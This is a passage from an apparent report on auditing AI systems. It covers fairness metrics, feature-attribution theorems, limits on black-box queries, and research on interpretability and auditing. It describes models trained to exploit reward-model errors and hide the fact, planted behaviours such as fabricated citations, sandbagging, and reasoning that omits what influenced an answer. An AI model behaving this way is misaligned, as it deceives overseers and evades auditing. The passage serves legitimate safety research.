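| Predictive value | 60% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% | 40% | 37% |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They required a score to be calibrated within each group, so that of the people in a group given a 70% chance of some outcome, 70% experience it. They also required the average score to be the same across groups, both among people who experience the outcome and among those who do not. A score can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

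An auditor therefore has to choose a standard, and should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise a company and its critics can each pick the measure that suits them and still report correct figures. Both sides in the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores could cite accurate statistics because the two groups of defendants reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the Florida court data that Chouldechova analysed.

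The choice depends on whom each error harms. In hiring, errors most directly harm suitable applicants whom the system rejects, so the false negative rate matters most to applicants. In bail decisions, they most directly harm defendants whom the court wrongly treats as high risk, so the false positive rate matters more. The balance changes again if a high score leads to extra support instead of a harsher penalty. Chouldechova therefore calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

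The available data may restrict the choice further. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, so an auditor cannot calculate either error rate from the employer's records alone. Selection rates can be calculated without that information, which probably helps explain why regulators and auditors rely on them. Even when outcomes are available, the measurements may be biased. If supervisors underrate women's work, the women's base rate will look lower than it is, and every figure that depends on it will be wrong.

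Auditors still need judgement, however many fairness measures they use. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair, because two groups can match on every listed criterion and still differ in a way the list omits. A checklist can still reveal particular kinds of unfairness, and auditors can usefully report which criteria a system met, but that evidence does not justify certifying the system as fair without qualification.

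### What feature attributions leave open

A rejected applicant usually cares less about group averages than about what would have changed her own result. In the earlier example, the feature attributions were minus nine points for her employment gap and plus two for her forklift licence, relative to the average score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large class of methods and models, such attributions do not imply that a shorter gap would have raised her score, although they seem to.

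Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or a blank image. The applicant's explanation is complete because −9 and +2 add up to −7, and she scored seven points below the average. A method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If a model simply adds points for experience to points for a licence, the attribution for experience must be the same as if experience were the model's only input.

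SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. SHAP compares the model's output with and without a feature, across many combinations of the other features, and takes a weighted average of the differences. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Their mathematical properties are part of their appeal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that, among methods that follow a straight line from the baseline, only Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, linearity and a few other conditions.

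Completeness, however, forces a method to depend on a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that gives every input the same score, say 50. No feature affects the output, so each one should receive an attribution of zero. But if the attributions had to add up to the score, without a baseline, they would have to total 50. Subtracting a baseline score of 50 removes the contradiction, but the attribution for one applicant then depends on how the model scores other inputs, which may be nothing like hers.

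Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the consequence with models that have a single feature. The user wants to know how the model behaves within 0.2 of the input 0.1, and the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 0.1 minus the average output over the baseline, a calculation that doesn't use the model's slope near 0.1.

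For example, suppose one model outputs x and another outputs 0.2 − x for x between −0.1 and 0.3. Both output 0.1 at the input of interest, x = 0.1, but raising the input increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. If each model's output also averages 0.1 over the rest of the baseline, both receive an attribution of zero. A user who took zero to mean "this feature has no effect here" would be wrong about both models, and couldn't tell from the attribution whether either model's output rises or falls with the input.

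Conversely, the attribution can change while the model's behaviour near the input stays the same. If we take the model whose output equals x between −0.1 and 0.3 and lower its outputs elsewhere until they average −1.15, its average over the whole baseline falls to −0.9. The attribution therefore rises from zero to one.

The general theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any behaviour near an input and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output. In the worst case, their probability of being right when the output would increase and their probability of being right when it would decrease add up to at most 100%, the same total as tossing a coin.

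The theorem assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to bend outside the neighbourhood of interest, as ordinary neural networks are, and that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It does not apply to linear models, where a feature has the same effect everywhere and SHAP and Integrated Gradients both recover it, or to methods that lack completeness or linearity. The plain gradient, which measures the model's slope at the input, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for these changes because they depend on the baseline.

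Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a shorter employment gap would have helped the applicant, the vendor can change eighteen months to six and run the model again. This resembles what the EU Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Broader questions take more evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features could take roughly 20,000, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number grows exponentially with the number of features.

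*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking features by importance when some of them carry much the same information, as age and years of experience often do. Two equally accurate models may rely on such features differently, one mostly on age and the other mostly on experience. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then change when the vendor retrains the system, even if its accuracy stays the same. A stable ranking will misdescribe at least one of the models. Averaging attributions over many models gives a steadier result but no longer ranks the related features against each other, though their order may be what is in dispute when an applicant suspects age discrimination.

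### What a finite number of queries can certify

Direct queries show how a system behaves on particular inputs, but certifying the whole system requires generalizing from the inputs tested to all the others. Suppose a fault affects one input in 1,000. A random query misses it with probability 0.999, and m independent queries all miss it with probability 0.999^m. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that an auditor needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding such a fault, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

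The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. If 3,000 random queries reveal no fault, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that any fault affects no more than about one input in 1,000. If a vendor processes a million applications a year, such a fault could still affect up to about 1,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognise the fault, which is reasonable for a crash but less so for a subtly unfair score.

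The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how often the relevant inputs occur in the test, which may differ from how often they occur in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on very little snow, though a driver in a snowy region would meet it on nearly every trip. If such inputs are rare enough in the tests, no analysis of the results can reliably estimate the risk in use. White-box access can help, because an auditor can look for the internal activity associated with a fault, but the estimate then depends on how accurately the auditor's tools detect that activity.

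An auditor can do better than random sampling by choosing each query based on earlier answers, but *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that a minimum number of queries is still needed, even when the company answers honestly. The minimum grows with the variety of models that the auditor has to consider possible. For example, an auditor can rule out most alternatives after a few answers if they know the system is a simple points table, but not if they know nothing about it.

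All of these calculations assume that the auditor is testing the same model that is in use, which a black-box audit cannot guarantee.

In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much uncertainty remains when an auditor can check only a fixed number of decisions. They assume that nothing connects the checked decisions with the rest. Under that assumption, the selection-rate gap in use could exceed the gap in the audited model by at least (N − B)/s, where B is the number of decisions checked, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if changed.

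In the hiring example, those decisions are the 500 rejections of men and the 400 passes for women, so N is 900. If the auditor checks 300 decisions, the bound is (900 − 300)/1,000, or 60 percentage points. Even after choosing those 300 as well as possible, the auditor can be sure only that the gap in use is at most 70 points. If the auditor can assume that the same model makes all the decisions, a random sample of 150 men and 150 women gives a margin of roughly 11 points. Most of what an ordinary audit seems to show therefore depends on that assumption.

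Verma, Manisha and Gujar also consider an auditor whose chosen decisions must give a reasonably accurate estimate of the audited model's gap. This requirement can increase the remaining uncertainty, because the auditor can no longer concentrate on the decisions that most affect the bound.

### Remedies and what they assume

Several groups have proposed ways to strengthen the link between the audit and the system in use. These proposals replace the assumption that the company is honest with assumptions that an auditor may find easier to check.

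*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that uses what the auditor already knows about the task. The auditor first collects a private set of cases with known correct answers, then sets a limit on how often a competent, honest model should disagree with those answers. The auditor might base this limit on the error rate of the best available models. The auditor then sends the cases to the company and checks whether the selection-rate gap is acceptable and whether the answers are as accurate as an honest model's should be. If the answers look fair but are less accurate than expected, the auditor has reason to question them.

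The method assumes that the auditor's answers are close to the truth and that an honest company would stay within the limit. It also requires secrecy, because the second check provably gives no guarantee if the company knows what the auditor expects. The formula for the probability of catching a dishonest company also assumes that every model within the limit is equally likely. If there is no gap between the groups in the auditor's own data, that probability is zero, because the auditor already expects answers without a gap.

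This works less well on harder tasks. In simulated audits with up to 5,000 cases, the unfairness that could escape detection fell towards zero when the task was to recognise whether a person in a photograph was smiling, but some remained when the task was to predict from US census data whether someone had a job. Honest models make more mistakes on the harder task, so the auditor has to tolerate more disagreement. Hiring is probably closer to the census task, since experienced recruiters often disagree about who is suitable.

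*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an audit in which the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will examine. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the results by sending a cryptographic digest, a short code that would reveal any later change. The auditor then draws a random sample and retrieves only those answers, using private information retrieval, a technique for fetching records from a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor calculates the gap from these answers and compares some of them with answers known from another source, such as the company's public service.

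This protocol needs the company's participation, so its designers assume a regulator that can require it. The candidate cases must represent the people the system assesses, because the auditor learns nothing about anyone outside that set. The auditor must also know some of the answers independently, and the company must not be able to tell which cases those are. Retrieval was fairly quick, taking about 28 milliseconds per answer from a 128-mebibyte database and under four seconds from an eight-gibibyte one.

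The estimated benefit varies widely between datasets. With 50 known answers, Godinot and colleagues estimate a 90% probability of detecting dishonesty in a test of racial disparity on the COMPAS data, compared with 68% for an ordinary black-box audit. For a dataset of social media posts in which the smallest language group made up only 8% of cases, the probabilities were 2.8% and 1.5%. These figures come from a formula applied to real data, not from trials with dishonest companies. The proof shows that a certain number of false answers would be enough to pass the audit, but not that fewer would fail, so the actual probability of detection on the COMPAS data could be lower than 90%.

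Cryptographic proofs about a committed model offer the strongest guarantee. Before the audit, the company publishes a digest of the model's parameters, which commits the company to that model without revealing the parameters. When the model assesses an applicant, the company supplies the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it from this application. An auditor can check that this is true without learning anything else, including the model's parameters. According to Godinot and colleagues, other researchers have used such proofs to show that a company trained a decision tree under fairness constraints, and to certify fairness on the data that a model receives during use.

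The guarantee covers only what the company has proved. If the proof concerns a test dataset, the auditor has to assume that the dataset is representative. To link the audit to real decisions, the company also has to produce proofs for those decisions, and somebody has to check them. The method works only if the cryptography is sound and the company cooperates and has enough computing power. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that such techniques are more intrusive and technically restrictive than their own and are still awaiting adoption. Secure hardware that records which program it is running could serve a similar purpose with less computation, but the auditor would have to trust its manufacturer.

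None of these methods reduces sampling error or settles which fairness measure to use. An auditor could have proof that the committed model rejected nine of ten disabled applicants and still have too little data to tell whether the result was due to chance.

### Worst cases and ordinary systems

A theorem that rules out a reliable method often shows only that every method fails on some model, not how common such models are. Models trained on data, usually to make accurate predictions, may behave more regularly than the worst case. The formula for sampling error is different because it describes ordinary random samples from any system.

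Verma, Manisha and Gujar tested their bound with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and with neural networks. The gaps these models could conceal were always smaller than the bound, which holds even for a model of unlimited flexibility. Checking more decisions reduced the gaps further but did not eliminate them. An auditor who knows what kind of model a company uses can therefore certify more than the general theorem supports, if the company's description is accurate.

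Well-chosen queries can also work better in practice than the worst case implies. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that uses a small language model to imitate the larger model under audit and sends the queries most likely to reduce uncertainty. It needed considerably fewer queries than the methods it was compared with, even when the small model was much simpler than the commercial model it imitated. The result concerns one measure, the difference between groups in how well the model ranks cases. It is consistent with the lower bounds, which also cover less predictable models.

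The conflict between fairness measures is often less severe than the theorem implies, because the theorem concerns exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that if an auditor allows a small margin of error, many models can have nearly equal predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates, even when base rates differ moderately, and it finds such models on five real datasets. Greater accuracy can also narrow the gap. In the hiring example, a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% forced the false positive rates 13 points apart. With a predictive value of 90% and a false negative rate of 10%, the false positive rates would be 10% for men and 6.7% for women, a difference that many auditors would accept.

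For feature attributions, results outside the worst case are less reassuring. Bilodeau and colleagues randomly chose curves from a family of simple curves to which their main theorem does not apply. Under the conditions they set, any complete and linear method gave the wrong direction of change for at least a quarter of the curves. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to random guessing in most of their experiments with neural networks trained on real data. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

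## Laboratory tests of explanation and interpretability tools

Bilodeau and colleagues could tell when an attribution was wrong because they asked only whether the output rises or falls when a feature changes, which they could check by running the model. Most explanations go further, for example by giving an applicant's employment gap as the reason the screening system rejected her. Researchers usually cannot check such an explanation because they do not know the true cause of the model's output.

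Researchers test explanation and interpretability tools in situations where they already know at least part of the answer. They can scramble a model and see whether the explanation changes, slip a hint into a question and see whether the model's written reasoning mentions it, or plant a fault and see whether auditors find it. They can also edit the input to an unmodified model and measure what happens. All these experiments give up some realism to get a known answer, and much of the argument about them is over how much the lost realism matters.

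### Early checks on feature attributions

A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned parameters of image classifiers with random numbers and drew the maps again. A classifier with random parameters no longer recognises anything, so a map that reflects what the model has learned should change substantially. Some methods passed this test, including the plain gradient. Others, such as Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same map, mostly an outline of the object. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird" even when the classifier cannot recognise birds.

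The check can only rule methods out. A map that changes with the model must depend on it in some way, but it may still highlight the wrong pixels.

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared popular attribution methods on the same predictions. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, how to rank them and even whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Data scientists they interviewed regularly ran into such conflicts and tended to settle them by rule of thumb or by going with a favourite method. Two conflicting attributions cannot both be right answers to the same question, but the theorems about baselines suggest that they may be answers to different questions. Researchers can't tell which method to believe just by comparing the methods with each other, so they need an independent answer to check them against.

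### Whether stated reasoning mentions a hint

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which looks like a ready-made explanation of each answer. Researchers can test whether the reasoning explains the answer by adding something to the question that might change the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark very probably caused the switch, and reasoning that argues for C without mentioning the professor has left out something that influenced the answer.

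Chen and colleagues tested two models this way in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Written hints changed the answer to the one they suggested in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size made little difference to its rate.

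How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint, so a test that used only one kind could give a misleadingly high or low rate. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of hints saying that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

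The scoring method could also affect the result. Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and Young suggests that plainer hints, updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement may all have contributed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that three ways of scoring the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For the professor hint, two of Young's scoring methods differed much more, giving 53.9% and 97.3%. The method that gave 97.3% accepts any telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sends only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. For the 53.9% figure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion and then gives a seemingly separate argument for the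 same answer would meet the first standard but could fail the second.

Neither standard is obviously right. A mention is enough for an auditor checking whether a warning sign appears anywhere in the text, but not for someone who wants the real reason for a decision. The choice of standard affects how the models rank as well as the overall rate. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one of these scoring methods and seventh by the other.

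Which text people read also matters. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but their final answers did so in only about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. That may be too strong, since a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out a lot. Either way, a rejected applicant who receives only the summary doesn't see what was left out.

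A failed hint test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If the reasoning omits a hint that changed the answer, it is incomplete in that case, whatever the reason for the omission, but reasoning that mentions the hint may still omit other influences that researchers did not introduce. Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reading a model's reasoning can help people catch dangerous behaviour even if the text does not exactly match the computation.

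### A hidden objective and four teams

Auditors often don't know what, if anything, is wrong with a model. In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and challenge auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarises the best-known auditing game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of getting high marks from reward models, the automated graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model first learned about 52 invented errors in these graders, such as giving high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. It then learned to exploit 47 of them. Afterwards it also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just 47 separate habits. It did not normally disclose any of this.

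Four teams received one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the others that shared it. The three teams with access to a sample of the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. The successful teams' breakthrough was finding the small set of training documents that described the graders' errors. They could then read the full list or ask the model what it knew about the subject.

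The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. The researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active and found one that responded to text about errors in reward models. The researcher seemed to have found the model's secret by examining its internal activity.

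Anthropic then found that a simpler method, an ordinary search of the training documents with the same sentence as the query, turned up the crucial documents equally well. The autoencoder had an advantage in another case. If an auditor sees the model put chocolate in an omelette and searches the data for that recipe, the search returns only recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about graders' errors. Switching those features on and off also showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

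The game involved only four teams and one model, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors would succeed elsewhere. There may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault, and most outside auditors never see any training data. Anthropic concluded that its results did not establish whether interpretability helps auditors in practice.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built software agents that use a language model to investigate another model, and that researchers can rerun as often as they like. A single copy of its investigator agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this game to develop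 it. A second agent designs tests for behaviours that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. A third agent looks for anything concerning and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person has to read the many transcripts it flags.

### AuditBench and the tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an agent of this kind to compare tools. Their benchmark consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include inventing citations about AI safety, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, each with weaker or stronger training in concealment, which gives four versions. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a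 model and then submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best on behaviours that show up in most conversations, such as flattery. The most useful addition was a black-box tool that gives the model fragments of plain text to continue. Outside the format of a conversation, the model may reveal things that it would not say as an assistant. When a helper model wrote varied fragments and returned all the results together, the success rate rose to 58.0%. Two other black-box techniques reached 53.2% and 51.6% with a helper model. Without one, all three did about as well as chat alone.

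White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker concealment training. On these models, the five tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the same concealment training that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, the average stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points.

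Some tools helped much more with particular models than they did on average. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, simulated user messages raised success to 14 or 15 of 16 runs, and none of the white-box tools helped.

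Black-box access is not always enough, however. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with such access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The winning tool's score in *AuditBench* also depended partly on how the researchers planted the faults. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, which are plain text, but its gains were much smaller on models that had learned from conversations.

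Developers often test a tool by checking whether its output contains a clue to the planted fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that pass this check often fail to make the agent more successful, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the reason is that agents underuse tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never used it. Tools can also distract the agent. Honesty steering, a white-box technique, adds a pattern to the model's internal activity that is meant to make it more truthful. Steered models often reported faults they did not have, the agent investigated these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

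An auditing agent may fail to use a relevant clue from a tool. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. A more capable agent might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what tools reveal and what agents use may narrow as agents improve. Until then, showing that a tool produces relevant output is weak evidence that it will help anyone conduct an audit.

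### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran ordinary models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and picked out unexpected behaviours. To investigate a behaviour, it edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. A thorough investigation took 10 to 15 such experiments and cost about two dollars.

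In one case, a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses, treating max as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

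Further edits ruled out other causes. Gemma made the mistake about 93% of the time when the function appeared without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code did not cause it. With the names "upper" and "lower", it still made the mistake about 57% of the time. A comment explaining what the two parameters really did reduced the rate only to 73%. These results establish that the names made the difference, which gives researchers something to test explanations against, but they don't reveal what happens inside Gemma.

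The test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the system would do if the input were different. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second model, the predictor, a conversation and a claim, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. One such claim was that renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. True claims were about edits that had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false ones were about edits that had changed it by 15 or less. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had considered each of those edits worth trying.

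Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's internal activity. The three tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the activity at a chosen word. Researchers had used all three successfully in earlier audits. The researchers measured uplift, which is how much better predictors did with a tool than without one.

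None of the tools provided any. The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each figure is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
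| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to overturn this result. They changed the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings. They also repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on a set of more than 4,000 claims that included the vaguer cases they had filtered out. The tools gave no uplift in any of these versions.

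The tools' output changed the predictors' estimates, sometimes for the worse. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that reminding Gemma what a chatbot has to do would change its answer. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention whether programs can generate text, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate that the claim was true. In another case, Gemma had filled in a Twitch channel name, "xqc", that the user never mentioned, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, it had leaned towards the right answer.

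Across many cases, the gains and losses cancelled out. The natural-language autoencoder made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

The output nearly always described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues to a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already work out from the conversation.

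The same method can test a model's own account of itself. In a case described by Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Its reasoning had left out the effect of list position, which is the same sort of omission that hint tests detect, although no one had supplied a hint in this case.

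The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved greatly and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. A different model trained on the same data predicted equally well, so the experiment provided no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behaviour but made strong readers' predictions worse, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

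### Whether success on planted faults carries over

The same kinds of tools that help in auditing games did not improve results in this test. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted fault tends to leave something unusual to find, while a natural mistake may not. If researchers have trained a model to guard a secret word, for example, an auditor can read the model's activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In this test, the names max and min are already in the prompt, and the auditor has to determine whether they caused the error.

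That is plausible, but the two designs also set different tasks. In an auditing game the auditor has to discover an unknown fault, whereas in the test by Karvonen and colleagues the predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge a proposed cause. A tool might be good for the first task and useless for the second, whether or not anybody planted the fault. Researchers could separate the effects of these two differences by giving predictors the same kind of claims about planted faults.

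*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that planting makes some faults too easy to find. The researchers planted three harmless habits in small language models, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. The success of the interpretability tools still varied widely between training methods, and the method that made a habit easiest to find differed between habits.

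Szablewski and colleagues also tried to reproduce more natural ways for a model to acquire a habit. When they mixed the habit into a standard stage of training instead of adding it afterwards, an investigator using activation oracles identified it only 10.8% of the time. When they trained models to imitate the outputs of a model that already had a habit, the success rate was 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for models in which they had planted the habit directly. Even these figures generally come from comparing a model's activity with that of the original, unaltered model, which the auditor of a commercial product may not have. The models were also very small, with about a billion parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the same differences appear in large ones.

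Planting can also make tools look worse than they are. *Pando* (2026) tests tools on models with planted decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. It argues that failures in such a simple setting are informative, because a tool that struggles there is unlikely to cope with a real audit. This assumes that planting a rule leaves the model otherwise normal. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that this was often not the case. The models' scores for general conversation had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 47%.

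Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules again with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, but it means that a tool may sometimes fail because the researchers have damaged the model, a problem that an auditor of a real product would not face.

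A newer test by the same researchers, from October 2026, had somewhat better results for white-box tools. They planted biases in a general-purpose chat model, so that a patient's sex, age or race affected its answers to medical questions, and had an agent audit 163 versions of the model. The agent could question the model and read its reasoning, with or without a white-box tool. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without a white-box tool, the agent's performance depended largely on whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias, which is the kind of disclosure that hint tests measure.

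A success rate from a single method of planting faults is hard to interpret, because it could overstate or understate how well a tool finds natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models that researchers have altered in several ways. If a tool worked on all of them, its success would be harder to attribute to one planting method, though it would still need testing on natural faults.

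Using natural faults also creates a selection problem. Karvonen and colleagues could include only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses and changed sharply after a simple edit. The faults that most worry safety auditors may be rare, or may depend on something that no single edit removes. The method would suit a screening model that marks down applications with women's names, but investigators might never notice a model that behaves properly only when it detects an audit. Researchers can plant faults to study such cases before they occur in practice.

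### Whether read-only prediction is a fair test

An obvious objection to the test by Karvonen and colleagues is that the predictors could read the target model's activity but could not change it. This ruled out steering, along with every method that traces causes by altering the model, and some of the tools work best this way. When Anthropic investigated why its model put chocolate in an omelette, the decisive step was switching features on and off.

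Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason for the rule. The right answer in their test is the result of editing the prompt, so a predictor that could edit the prompt would obtain the answer directly, and one that could alter the model's internals could get close to it. But the rule also limits what the result covers. Three tools for reading activity did not improve predictors' judgments about causes, which does not show that white-box access is useless. Nobody knows how high a perfect reader of activity could score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

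Karvonen and colleagues accept that anyone with black-box access could settle their test questions by editing the prompt. They defend the tests on the grounds that companies use interpretability tools mainly where no such check exists, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and did not say so. If a tool can't identify causes when researchers can check its answers, they have less reason to trust it when they can't.

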